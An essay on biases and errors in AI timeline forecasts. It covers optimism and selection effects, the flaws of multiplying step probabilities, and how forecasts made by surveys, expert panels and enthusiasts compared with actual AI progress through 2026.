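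Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that the method behind these studies is unsound. Their simulations produced the same lopsided pattern without any bias, and their five experiments found no evidence of bias.

An invented case shows one way this can happen. Ann and Ben both have healthy habits that halve their odds of getting a disease. Ann thinks that 40% of people get it and Ben thinks 20%, and both then learn that the true figure is 30%. Applying Bayes' rule, Ann lowers her own risk estimate from 25% to 17.6%, and Ben raises his from 11.1% to 17.6%. Each was wrong by ten points about the average, but Ann changed her estimate by 7.4 points after good news, while Ben changed his by only 6.5 after bad news. An experimenter who expected equal changes would conclude that people give more weight to good news, although Ann and Ben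 both updated correctly.

The effect still has defenders. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision*, which compares people's answers directly with Bayes' rule, found widespread "conservatism": people changed their minds less than the evidence justified. Conservatism may lead a forecaster to keep an early date after failures, or a sceptic to keep a late date after successes. The asymmetry is in doubt even for the personal risks where researchers claimed to find it, so there is little basis for building it into a correction of AI timelines.

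### The experts who know most

Studies of technology experts are closer to the case of AI. Many use the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers in between. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) examined a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998 in which experts rated their own knowledge. The more they said they knew, the more optimistic they were. Top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration.

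According to Tichy, this is because the experts are involved in their own fields and underestimate the problems of "realisation" (turning an idea into something that works) and "diffusion" (getting people to use it). A field may also attract optimists.

The optimism Tichy found may be weaker in AI forecasts, because it was most pronounced for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, and advanced AI is extremely pioneering. A gap between top experts and their colleagues also doesn't show which group is more accurate. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of methods for forecasting health technologies, mentions both Tichy's finding and research suggesting that greater expertise makes forecasts more accurate. Both can be true, since the thesis writers knew a lot about their own theses and still gave dates that were three weeks too early.

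Delphi panellists also give higher probabilities to developments they want and lower probabilities to those they don't. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, found this in six studies. The bias shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear. As with the voters of 1932, this doesn't show that the panellists' wishes came before their forecasts.

If wishes do distort the answers, a shared wish is the hardest to correct for, because averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions. Tichy advises mixing experts of different grades, kinds of knowledge and employers. For AI timelines, that would mean including people who know about electricity supply, medical licensing or office management, as well as people who train models.

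### Adding up the steps

A forecaster who thinks of every obstacle can still predict too early a date by combining the odds of each step incorrectly. Suppose a project needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of being on time. If delays in different steps are independent, the chance that all five are on time is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The schedule therefore has about a two-in-three chance of slipping, even though each step is likely to be on time.

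Now suppose four steps have to follow one another. The plan allows two years for each, but each has a 30% chance of taking five years instead. The average length of a step is:

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 years

Four steps therefore take 11.6 years on average, not eight. The eight-year plan uses the most likely length of every step, but if the delays are independent, it has only a 24% chance of coming true. The most likely outcome, at 41%, is a single delay and a total of 11 years. There is also an 8% chance of 17 years or more. Early finishes could make up only a little of the lost time, because a two-year step can run three years late but must save less than two years if it finishes early.

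### When the list makes the date too late

The same arithmetic can make a forecast much too pessimistic. A sceptic can list ten requirements for advanced AI, give each a seemingly generous 90% chance, and get a 35% chance of meeting them all. With twenty requirements, the chance falls to 12%, even if the sceptic has learned nothing new and only divided the same work into smaller pieces. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

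A part of a step should usually be more likely to succeed than the whole step. If a step with an 80% chance is split into two independent, equally likely parts, each part should get about 89%. People who are uneasy giving any part more than 90% will keep lowering the overall probability as they add detail.

Multiplying the plain probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, the same money, people and computers often affect all of them. Suppose funding has an 80% chance of holding up. If it does, each of the five steps has a 95% chance of being on time. If it dries up, each has only a 20% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are on time is now 62%, almost double the earlier figure. Someone who has watched four steps finish on time should give the fifth about a 95% chance.

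Linked delays can lower the median without changing the average. Suppose that in the four-step project a single cause delays either every step or none. The project then has a 70% chance of taking eight years and a 30% chance of taking twenty. The average is still 11.6 years, but the median drops from 11 years to eight. A critic of long lists can therefore use linked steps to argue for an earlier median, but not for an earlier average, and linking the steps also makes a very long delay more likely.

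A list of obstacles can also be too pessimistic if it leaves out alternative routes. If three separate approaches each have a 33% chance of working on time, the chance that at least one does is 70%. That figure is too high if all three need the same scarce chips, since a shortage would delay them together. Running the four steps at the same time instead of one after another would also shorten the project, from an average of 11.6 years to 4.3 if their delays are independent.

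Skipping the list of obstacles is still risky. Every list also omits obstacles nobody has thought of, and the students Buehler studied rarely mentioned even the kind they had met before.

### Listing obstacles by kind

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by defining the exact target and listing what it requires. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers, so a forecast of HLMI has to consider technical feasibility and cost. It can leave out whether people will be permitted to use the machines or will decide to buy them, except where these affect the money and data available for research. A forecast that machines will replace human workers has to include feasibility, cost, permission and buying decisions.

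Suppose someone is forecasting a robot that can look after frail people at home without human help. She asks four questions about 2040 and answers each one assuming that all the earlier answers are yes. The probabilities are invented.

| Question about 2040 | Chance if all earlier answers are yes | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility: can a robot do the work? | 70% | 70% |
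| Cost: is it cheaper than a human carer? | 90% | 63% |
| Regulation: may it work without supervision? | 60% | 38% |
| Adoption: do most care providers use it? | 50% | 19% |

She gives each answer on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded, so she can multiply the answers even if the steps are not independent. If a robot good enough to do the work would probably also satisfy the regulator, her 60% should already reflect that. Rival designs are different ways of reaching the same result, so she should count them in the first answer rather than in separate rows. She can test the table by splitting a row in two. If the total changes, she should recheck the numbers before accepting the new total.

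The later rows also have to account for how much time is left. A robot that first works in 2039 counts as feasible by 2040, but a regulator would have only a year to approve it. The 60% should cover that possibility as well as the case where the robot is ready in 2030.

Forecasters who agree about every row can still report 70% or 19%, depending on what they are forecasting. Kurzweil was wrong about the adoption of remote learning, and Tichy's experts underestimated diffusion problems, so the last rows deserve the closest scrutiny when the forecast includes adoption. If the forecast is only about whether the robot can do the work, slow regulators and reluctant care providers are not reasons to choose a later date.

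## Who makes the predictions and which ones get recorded

A set of forecasts can be too early even if every forecaster reasons well and remembers every obstacle. People who think advanced AI is near are more likely to go into AI research, and people in AI research make many of the forecasts, so the average of those forecasts will be early. Training forecasters to think about obstacles wouldn't fix this selection effect, because it comes from who is in the sample.

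A second selection effect shapes the record of past forecasts. A statement that AI will arrive by some year is more likely to end up in a book or a database than a statement that one doesn't know when it will arrive.

### How a hopeful field forms

Suppose many students guess how long advanced AI will take, and the true wait is 30 years. On a scale of natural logarithms, their guesses form a bell curve centered on 30 years, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Half of the guesses are too low and half too high, and about two-thirds fall between 15 and 60 years. Only the most hopeful fifth of the students go into AI research.

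The median entrant is more hopeful than nine-tenths of all the students, which puts her 1.28 standard deviations below the middle of the curve. Her guess is:

30 × e^(−1.28 × 0.7) ≈ 12 years

A survey of this field would give a median forecast of 12 years, which is 18 years too early. The researchers would also seem to agree rather well, because no student who guessed more than 17 years entered the field. The students who stayed out have a median of 36 years, which is six years too late. The researchers are the smaller group, but their error accounts for three-quarters of the 24-year gap between the two medians.

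Real fields don't have such a strict entrance. If half of the hopeful fifth and a tenth of everyone else enter, the median entrant says about 16 years. If the entrance stays strict but people's guesses are spread half as widely, the median entrant says 19 years. Selection therefore distorts the median most on questions where guesses differ widely, as they do about advanced AI.

Something similar can happen whenever people choose what to work on. Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) showed that people who pick the action they think most likely to succeed will more often overestimate its chances than underestimate them. The people in his model are rational but start from different priors. If they shared a prior, an entrant who knew how people came to join the field could correct for this by reasoning that she probably joined because her guess was unusually low.

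### Four groups and 41 predictions

Most of the evidence that this has happened in AI comes from one collection of public statements. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them with timelines. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, cleaned up the collection and published it as the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. This version has 65 entries and leaves out duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions that one person made within ten years.

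AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares four kinds of people in this dataset. AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. The date for each person is the year from which their statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. These are the results for predictions made since 2000:

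| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The 70-year difference between futurists and "others" means little, because the median of six predictions depends on the two in the middle. The sorting was also quick and imprecise, as Katja Grace, who led the work at AI Impacts, admits in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015). She suspects that the colleague who did the sorting may have thought of people as futurists partly because they sounded confident about futuristic technology. If so, some of the difference in dates comes from how the groups were defined.

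The 18-year gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers is more believable. About 85% of the 13 AGI researchers, which would be 11, gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. But these predictions span at least 12 years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers tended to make theirs in earlier years. This matters because someone who predicted 2033 in 2001 expected a much longer wait than someone who predicted it in 2012.

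AI Impacts report, however, that computer scientists and other academics had fairly similar views in a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, although they had not looked into this in detail. Selection may explain the similarity. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the people in the 2011 survey overlapped significantly with those at a 2009 conference on AGI. Philosophers who attend such events are probably drawn by much the same interest as the computer scientists there.

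### Perhaps the insiders know more

AGI researchers might expect AI sooner because they are close enough to the work to know more about when it will arrive. Grace considers whether the shape of the data could distinguish this explanation from selection and the planning fallacy. If AGI researchers underestimate how long their own projects will take, their predicted waits should look like everyone else's, reduced by some fraction. If selection is responsible, their dates should look like the early end of the other AI researchers' dates. If they know more, there should be some dates that none of them predicts, or their predictions should be closer together. She found that all three explanations would produce similar graphs and that all roughly fit the data.

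AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* instead uses the gap between the groups to estimate an upper limit on selection bias. Selection, wishful thinking and the planning fallacy would all make insiders predict earlier dates than outsiders, and AI Impacts could think of few biases that would do the opposite. So selection probably accounts for no more than the gap, which is roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. Most of the error should be in the smaller group's predictions, as with the students.

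AI Impacts concludes from this that the predictions on record are probably too early "by roughly decades". The 18-year gap is weak support for that conclusion, because it is only an upper limit on the effect of selection. If half of the gap reflects real knowledge, selection explains only nine years, and the dataset doesn't rule that out.

Recent results give the insiders some support. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders had predicted slightly too much progress, AI experts too little, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, the least. If insiders predicted faster progress only because of selection, the outsiders' forecasts should have been more accurate. But most of these forecasts were about test scores, revenue and other near-term measures,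 and someone can be right about next year's models and still be decades too early about machines that do every job.

### Predictions that nobody writes down

Selective publication can make the recorded predictions earlier than those of the field as a whole. AI Impacts (2015) points out that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to worry and write about it than someone who expects it in a century. Publishers probably prefer more alarming books too. People also like to say things they think others don't believe, which favours very late dates as well as very early ones.

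Predictions can also be lost when someone compiles a list. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. The original MIRI dataset included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. A prediction like Kapor's is easy to omit because it doesn't give a date for when AI will arrive.

The dataset also contained several forecasts of exactly 70 years, from a group of people who apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The compilers entered the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other two. If the first option had been "within 40 years", the dataset would have had a cluster at 40 instead. AI Impacts tried to remove such cases, but it could not recover opinions that people never stated.

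They illustrate this with ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it. The other five aren't hiding their predictions, but have no reason to include them. If each person expects AI in the middle of a decade, the median of all ten predictions is 2050, but the median of the five on record is 2025.

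To estimate the effect of publication bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, in which people give a date because they are asked for one. Survey medians were 11 years later than public statements in one comparison of AI researchers and 23 years later in one comparison of people outside the field. About half of the surveys showed no clear difference. Overall, AI Impacts estimates that publication bias moves the median by less than a decade.

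The real gap may be somewhat larger, because the dates recorded from public statements are often later than the dates people actually expected. If someone says that AI will exist by 2060, the dataset records 2060, even if she privately expects it in 2035. Surveys usually ask for the expected date itself.

### The missing column of experts

The best-known claim about this dataset was Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines. They compared 62 "expert" predictions with 33 "non-expert" ones in the original version, and found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones put AI 16 to 25 years away. The graphs for the two groups were almost identical.

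Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Eight columns described how the person had arrived at the prediction, including one called "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were marked in that column, and the other 33 were not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

The label seems to cover experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, and also non-experts who relied on what experts told them. An AI researcher who built a model to get a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted AI researchers counted as an expert. Good and Kurzweil appeared in both groups, and so did the AI researchers Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Grace remarks that this overlap makes the similarity between expert and non-expert predictions less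 surprising. The repeats made up only a little over a tenth of the data, but other entries were also misclassified.

She did not have time to redo the analysis with a proper list of experts. Armstrong instead broke the edited data down by the four groups. The last column below gives the smallest group sizes that fit his percentages.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in over 75 years | Group size that fits |
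|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |

If those sizes are right, the figures include predictions from before 2000, and the 13% figure for "others" represents one person. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, but he thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. That reading is generous for AI researchers outside AGI, since nearly as many of them chose dates more than 75 years away.

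People who work on AI do give different dates from other people, but the correction doesn't show that their dates are better. Armstrong and Sotala had a separate reason for doubt, which didn't depend on the column. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these had placed AI about as many years ahead as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed, so a list of failures leaves out the long forecasts from every period.

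Forecasters have an incentive to choose a date about twenty years away, because it is soon enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove wrong during their current careers.

### Just in time to live forever

A popular explanation for early dates is that people predict that breakthroughs will arrive just before their own deaths. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that some of her colleagues at MIT hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she compared the dates when people expected this to become possible with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched for each person. This account comes from a book by Rodney Brooks. Maes never wrote up the talk and did not keep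 the data.

Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that in half of them it would come before the forecaster died, assuming the forecaster lived to 100. This is weak support for the Maes-Garreau law, under which the predicted date should fall near the end of the forecaster's life. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 100 could choose any date in the next sixty years and still be counted in that half.

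If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in the MIRI dataset, so a straight-line relationship with age would explain about 0.03% of the variation. Armstrong and Sotala tested the law differently, using 55 predictions from people whose lifespan they could estimate. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and some of those would have done so by chance.

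People may still mostly expect AI within their lifetimes, even if their age does not affect their forecasts. If forecasters of every age say "about twenty years", all but the oldest will have named a date they can hope to see. That would produce both Kelly's result and a correlation near zero.

AI Impacts suggests that the law could still hold for mind uploading, which might save the forecaster's life, but not for human-level AI, which wouldn't do so directly. The result is modest evidence against wishful thinking as a major cause of early AI timelines. However, people might also want AI soon for reasons other than a fear of dying, such as to benefit their career or company.

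### Labs, panels and money

Surveys since then have been far larger than the MIRI dataset. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The 2047 median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from this survey. They found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which eases the concern that the results were skewed by who chose to answer, but doesn't show whether hopeful people were more likely to become AI researchers in the first place.

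In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, so a different mix of countries would have produced a different date. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may contain too many optimists, but they cite AI Impacts for this, so their warning isn't independent evidence.

Selection should be even stronger inside AI companies. Most forecasts from the expert panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) predict far less progress than the leaders of AI labs do when they describe superintelligence as imminent. This gap would arise if the keenest believers go to work at the labs, but better information or a motive to exaggerate would also produce it. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, so a different panel might have given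 noticeably different medians.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, says that leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of AI, but that their weaknesses include selection bias and incentives to hype. The review also notes weaknesses in independent forecasters. Members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team, are unusually interested in AI, while superforecasters earned their reputation on near-term events and may be worse at predicting distant, unfamiliar ones. An ideal panel would consist of randomly chosen people who then became well informed about AI, but nobody knows how to assemble one.

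Company leaders also have money at stake. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that people define AGI loosely, in ways that suit the companies trying to build it, and that talk of its inevitability helps those companies raise capital. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Promises are cheap* that executives lose nothing by making bold promises, and that the press repeats them without mentioning conflicts of interest or how earlier promises turned out.

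Marcus's clearest case is Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) recounts that Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In August 2026, Musk said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The targets aren't quite the same, but 28 months after the first forecast, the predicted wait had only shrunk from about 20 months to 16.

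Having a motive doesn't make a forecast wrong, and executives don't all talk up the same things. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* mentions that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". Yet Suleyman's own big promises provoked Marcus to write about promises that are easy to make. An executive's statements about superintelligence may be a poor guide to his claims about his company's products.

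One way to look for exaggeration is to compare what people say in public with what they say when they have less to gain. The older data allow a rough comparison for AGI researchers. Their public statements had a median of 2033, against 2040 in a survey at the 2009 AGI conference and 2031 in a later set of interviews, so there is little sign that they shortened their dates for an audience. But most of them were not running companies, and far less money depended on the answer.

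## Which way recent AI forecasts have erred

Kurzweil and others mostly gave dates that were too early. Moving every new AI forecast back by as much as they were off works only if forecasters are still making the same mistake, and the forecasts that have come due since 2022 suggest that many are not. Panels of experts and superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. A group of enthusiasts, half of whom expected human-level machines by 2030, came close on most test scores and were far too low on revenue, though they expected faster progress than occurred on some other questions.

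The errors also depend on what people were forecasting. Capability forecasts predict what an AI system can do, such as its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to compare systems. Adoption forecasts predict how many people will use the technology or pay for it. Impact forecasts predict what will change as a result, such as how fast people work or what they worry about. AI revenue, one measure of adoption, has recently grown sooner than forecast. Kurzweil's record suggests the opposite error, with adoption predicted too early, because he was better at seeing what would be possible than what people would choose.

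### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

At the end of 2024, 421 people accepted an invitation from the website AI Digest to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, analysed the answers with the organisers. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. A sceptic would want to discount such early dates, but three-quarters of the forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

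The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Kind | Question | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| Capability | SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
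| Capability | Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | too low |
| Capability | OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Capability | FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| Adoption | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| Impact | Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | too high |

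The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after the announcement. For them, a forecast of 40% meant the score would less than double, whereas before the announcement it would have meant a twentyfold rise.

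On SWE-bench, the forecasters expected a single model to solve more than 87% of the problems, which was the share solved by at least one of the models Epoch had tested. Some reasoned that AI companies would work especially hard on this benchmark because they like to advertise their scores on it.

Among AI capabilities, forecasters were furthest off on hacking. Based on the reasons they gave, Epoch suspects that some didn't extend the existing trend and that others expected companies to hide high scores to avoid scrutiny. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch thinks it more likely in this case that forecasters simply underestimated how much the models could help people with biology.

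Individual enthusiasts could still expect faster progress than occurred. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had answered the survey about a week before o3 appeared.

### What the panels expected

People less enthusiastic about AI forecast its capabilities less accurately. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Thirty-eight of the 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

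AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had also given the actual scores on three benchmarks probabilities of 9.3% for MATH (competition problems), 7.2% for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 20.1% for QuALITY (questions about long texts). Experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across all four outcomes, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

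The four outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in language models could produce all four. The chance of all four happening was therefore higher than multiplying the separate forecasts would suggest, which gives about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. The outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four, and a good forecaster should expect a one-in-ten surprise fairly often. So the results show which way both groups erred on AI, but they are too few and too closely linked to show how large a correction the groups' other AI forecasts need.

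The same people were too hopeful about green technology. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

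These results make it hard to defend applying the same discount to all technology forecasts. Capturing a million tonnes of carbon dioxide requires people to finance and build a lot of machinery, whereas setting a benchmark record requires only one good model. Someone who pushed back their AI dates because carbon capture had fallen behind forecasts would have made their AI forecasts worse.

Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which makes simple rules look good.

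### An end-of-year forecast nearly reached in May

Most forecasts for the end of 2026 can't be scored yet, but one already looks low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. When the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its expert panel on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

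On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast. The experts' median forecast for the record at the end of December was only about 18 minutes higher.

The experts' longer forecast implies a sharp slowdown. The median expert, who puts AGI at 2050 if it comes this century, expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 and going from 3.4 to eight each take about 1.2 doublings, but the experts allowed eight months for the first and up to four years for the second. They may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow, but their forecast doesn't follow from the recent trend.

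Formal models can also predict AI progress too late. Cotra built a model that used comparisons with the brain to estimate when the computing needed for advanced AI would become affordable. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found that she had come close on spending and the price of computing but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by 200% a year. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the actual one. Cotra had said that she was less sure of this number than of any other in the model.

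### Revenue and public worry

Cotra says the conventional wisdom is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical usefulness. Her own errors for 2025 were in the opposite direction. She predicted annualized revenue of about $17 billion for the three companies, slightly above the survey's median, but it was over $30 billion.

Part of this error came from an outdated baseline. The survey gave forecasters a figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold, faster than forecasters expected.

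Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much customers benefit, so the revenue figures don't prove that AI has become as useful as enthusiasts say. But they are evidence against the idea that enthusiasts always overestimate how fast people will adopt AI.

Enthusiasts overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. The share of Americans calling technology the country's most important problem barely moved, though forecasters had expected it to rise to about five times its starting level. The question is a crude measure of worry, because someone who worries a great deal about AI but slightly more about prices isn't counted.

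An older forecast, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, shows the same gap between capability and impact. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy and lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also forecast a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not come. Moving all his dates later would have made the Diplomacy forecast worse, and would have improved the propaganda forecast only if the rise was merely delayed.

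### Developers who thought they were faster

Expectations exceeded results most in a trial of AI's effect on programmers' work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, so the two sets should have been about equally hard.

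For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected, on average, that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes. After the study, they believed it had cut the time to 80 minutes. The measured time was 119 minutes. Outside experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the study's design, had predicted 61 and 62 minutes, respectively.

Becker and colleagues warn that this does not prove AI tools are useless. The developers knew their projects unusually well, the projects had high standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI tool before. The result also applies only to the tools of early 2025.

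The more lasting finding is that people who had just done the work were still wrong about whether AI had helped. Many timelines rely on such impressions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has a simple model to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model takes the present speedup from AI, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling until the speedup reaches about 20 times. Kokotajlo estimates a doubling time of five months.

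Staff at Anthropic reported an average speedup of four times in an April 2026 survey. From that starting point, the speedup minus one has to grow from 3 to 19, which takes 2.7 doublings, or about 13 months. If the true speedup were 1.2 times, it would have to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 6.6 doublings, or about 33 months. Using the staff's estimate instead of the lower figure therefore makes the forecast date more than a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo starts from 2 times, partly because he thinks employees probably overestimate their own speedup.

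The figure of 1.2 comes from METR's follow-up to the trial, and the follow-up is hard to interpret. It began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because enthusiasts were leaving the sample. A growing share of developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity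 experiment*, an outside reanalysis from 2026, tried to adjust for the missing developers and tasks, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

If the returning developers' 18% is close to the truth, their original forecast of 24% may have been roughly right about how much AI would help, but too early.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding, takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, all by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario.

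*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

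AI research had sped up less than forecast, mainly because the authors had overestimated the initial speedup. One of them explained in a comment on the grading that they had published before the METR trial came out.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the graders averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. In a later update, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. Faster progress may explain some of the increase, but the group had also stopped counting the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which removed the large miss on SWE-bench.

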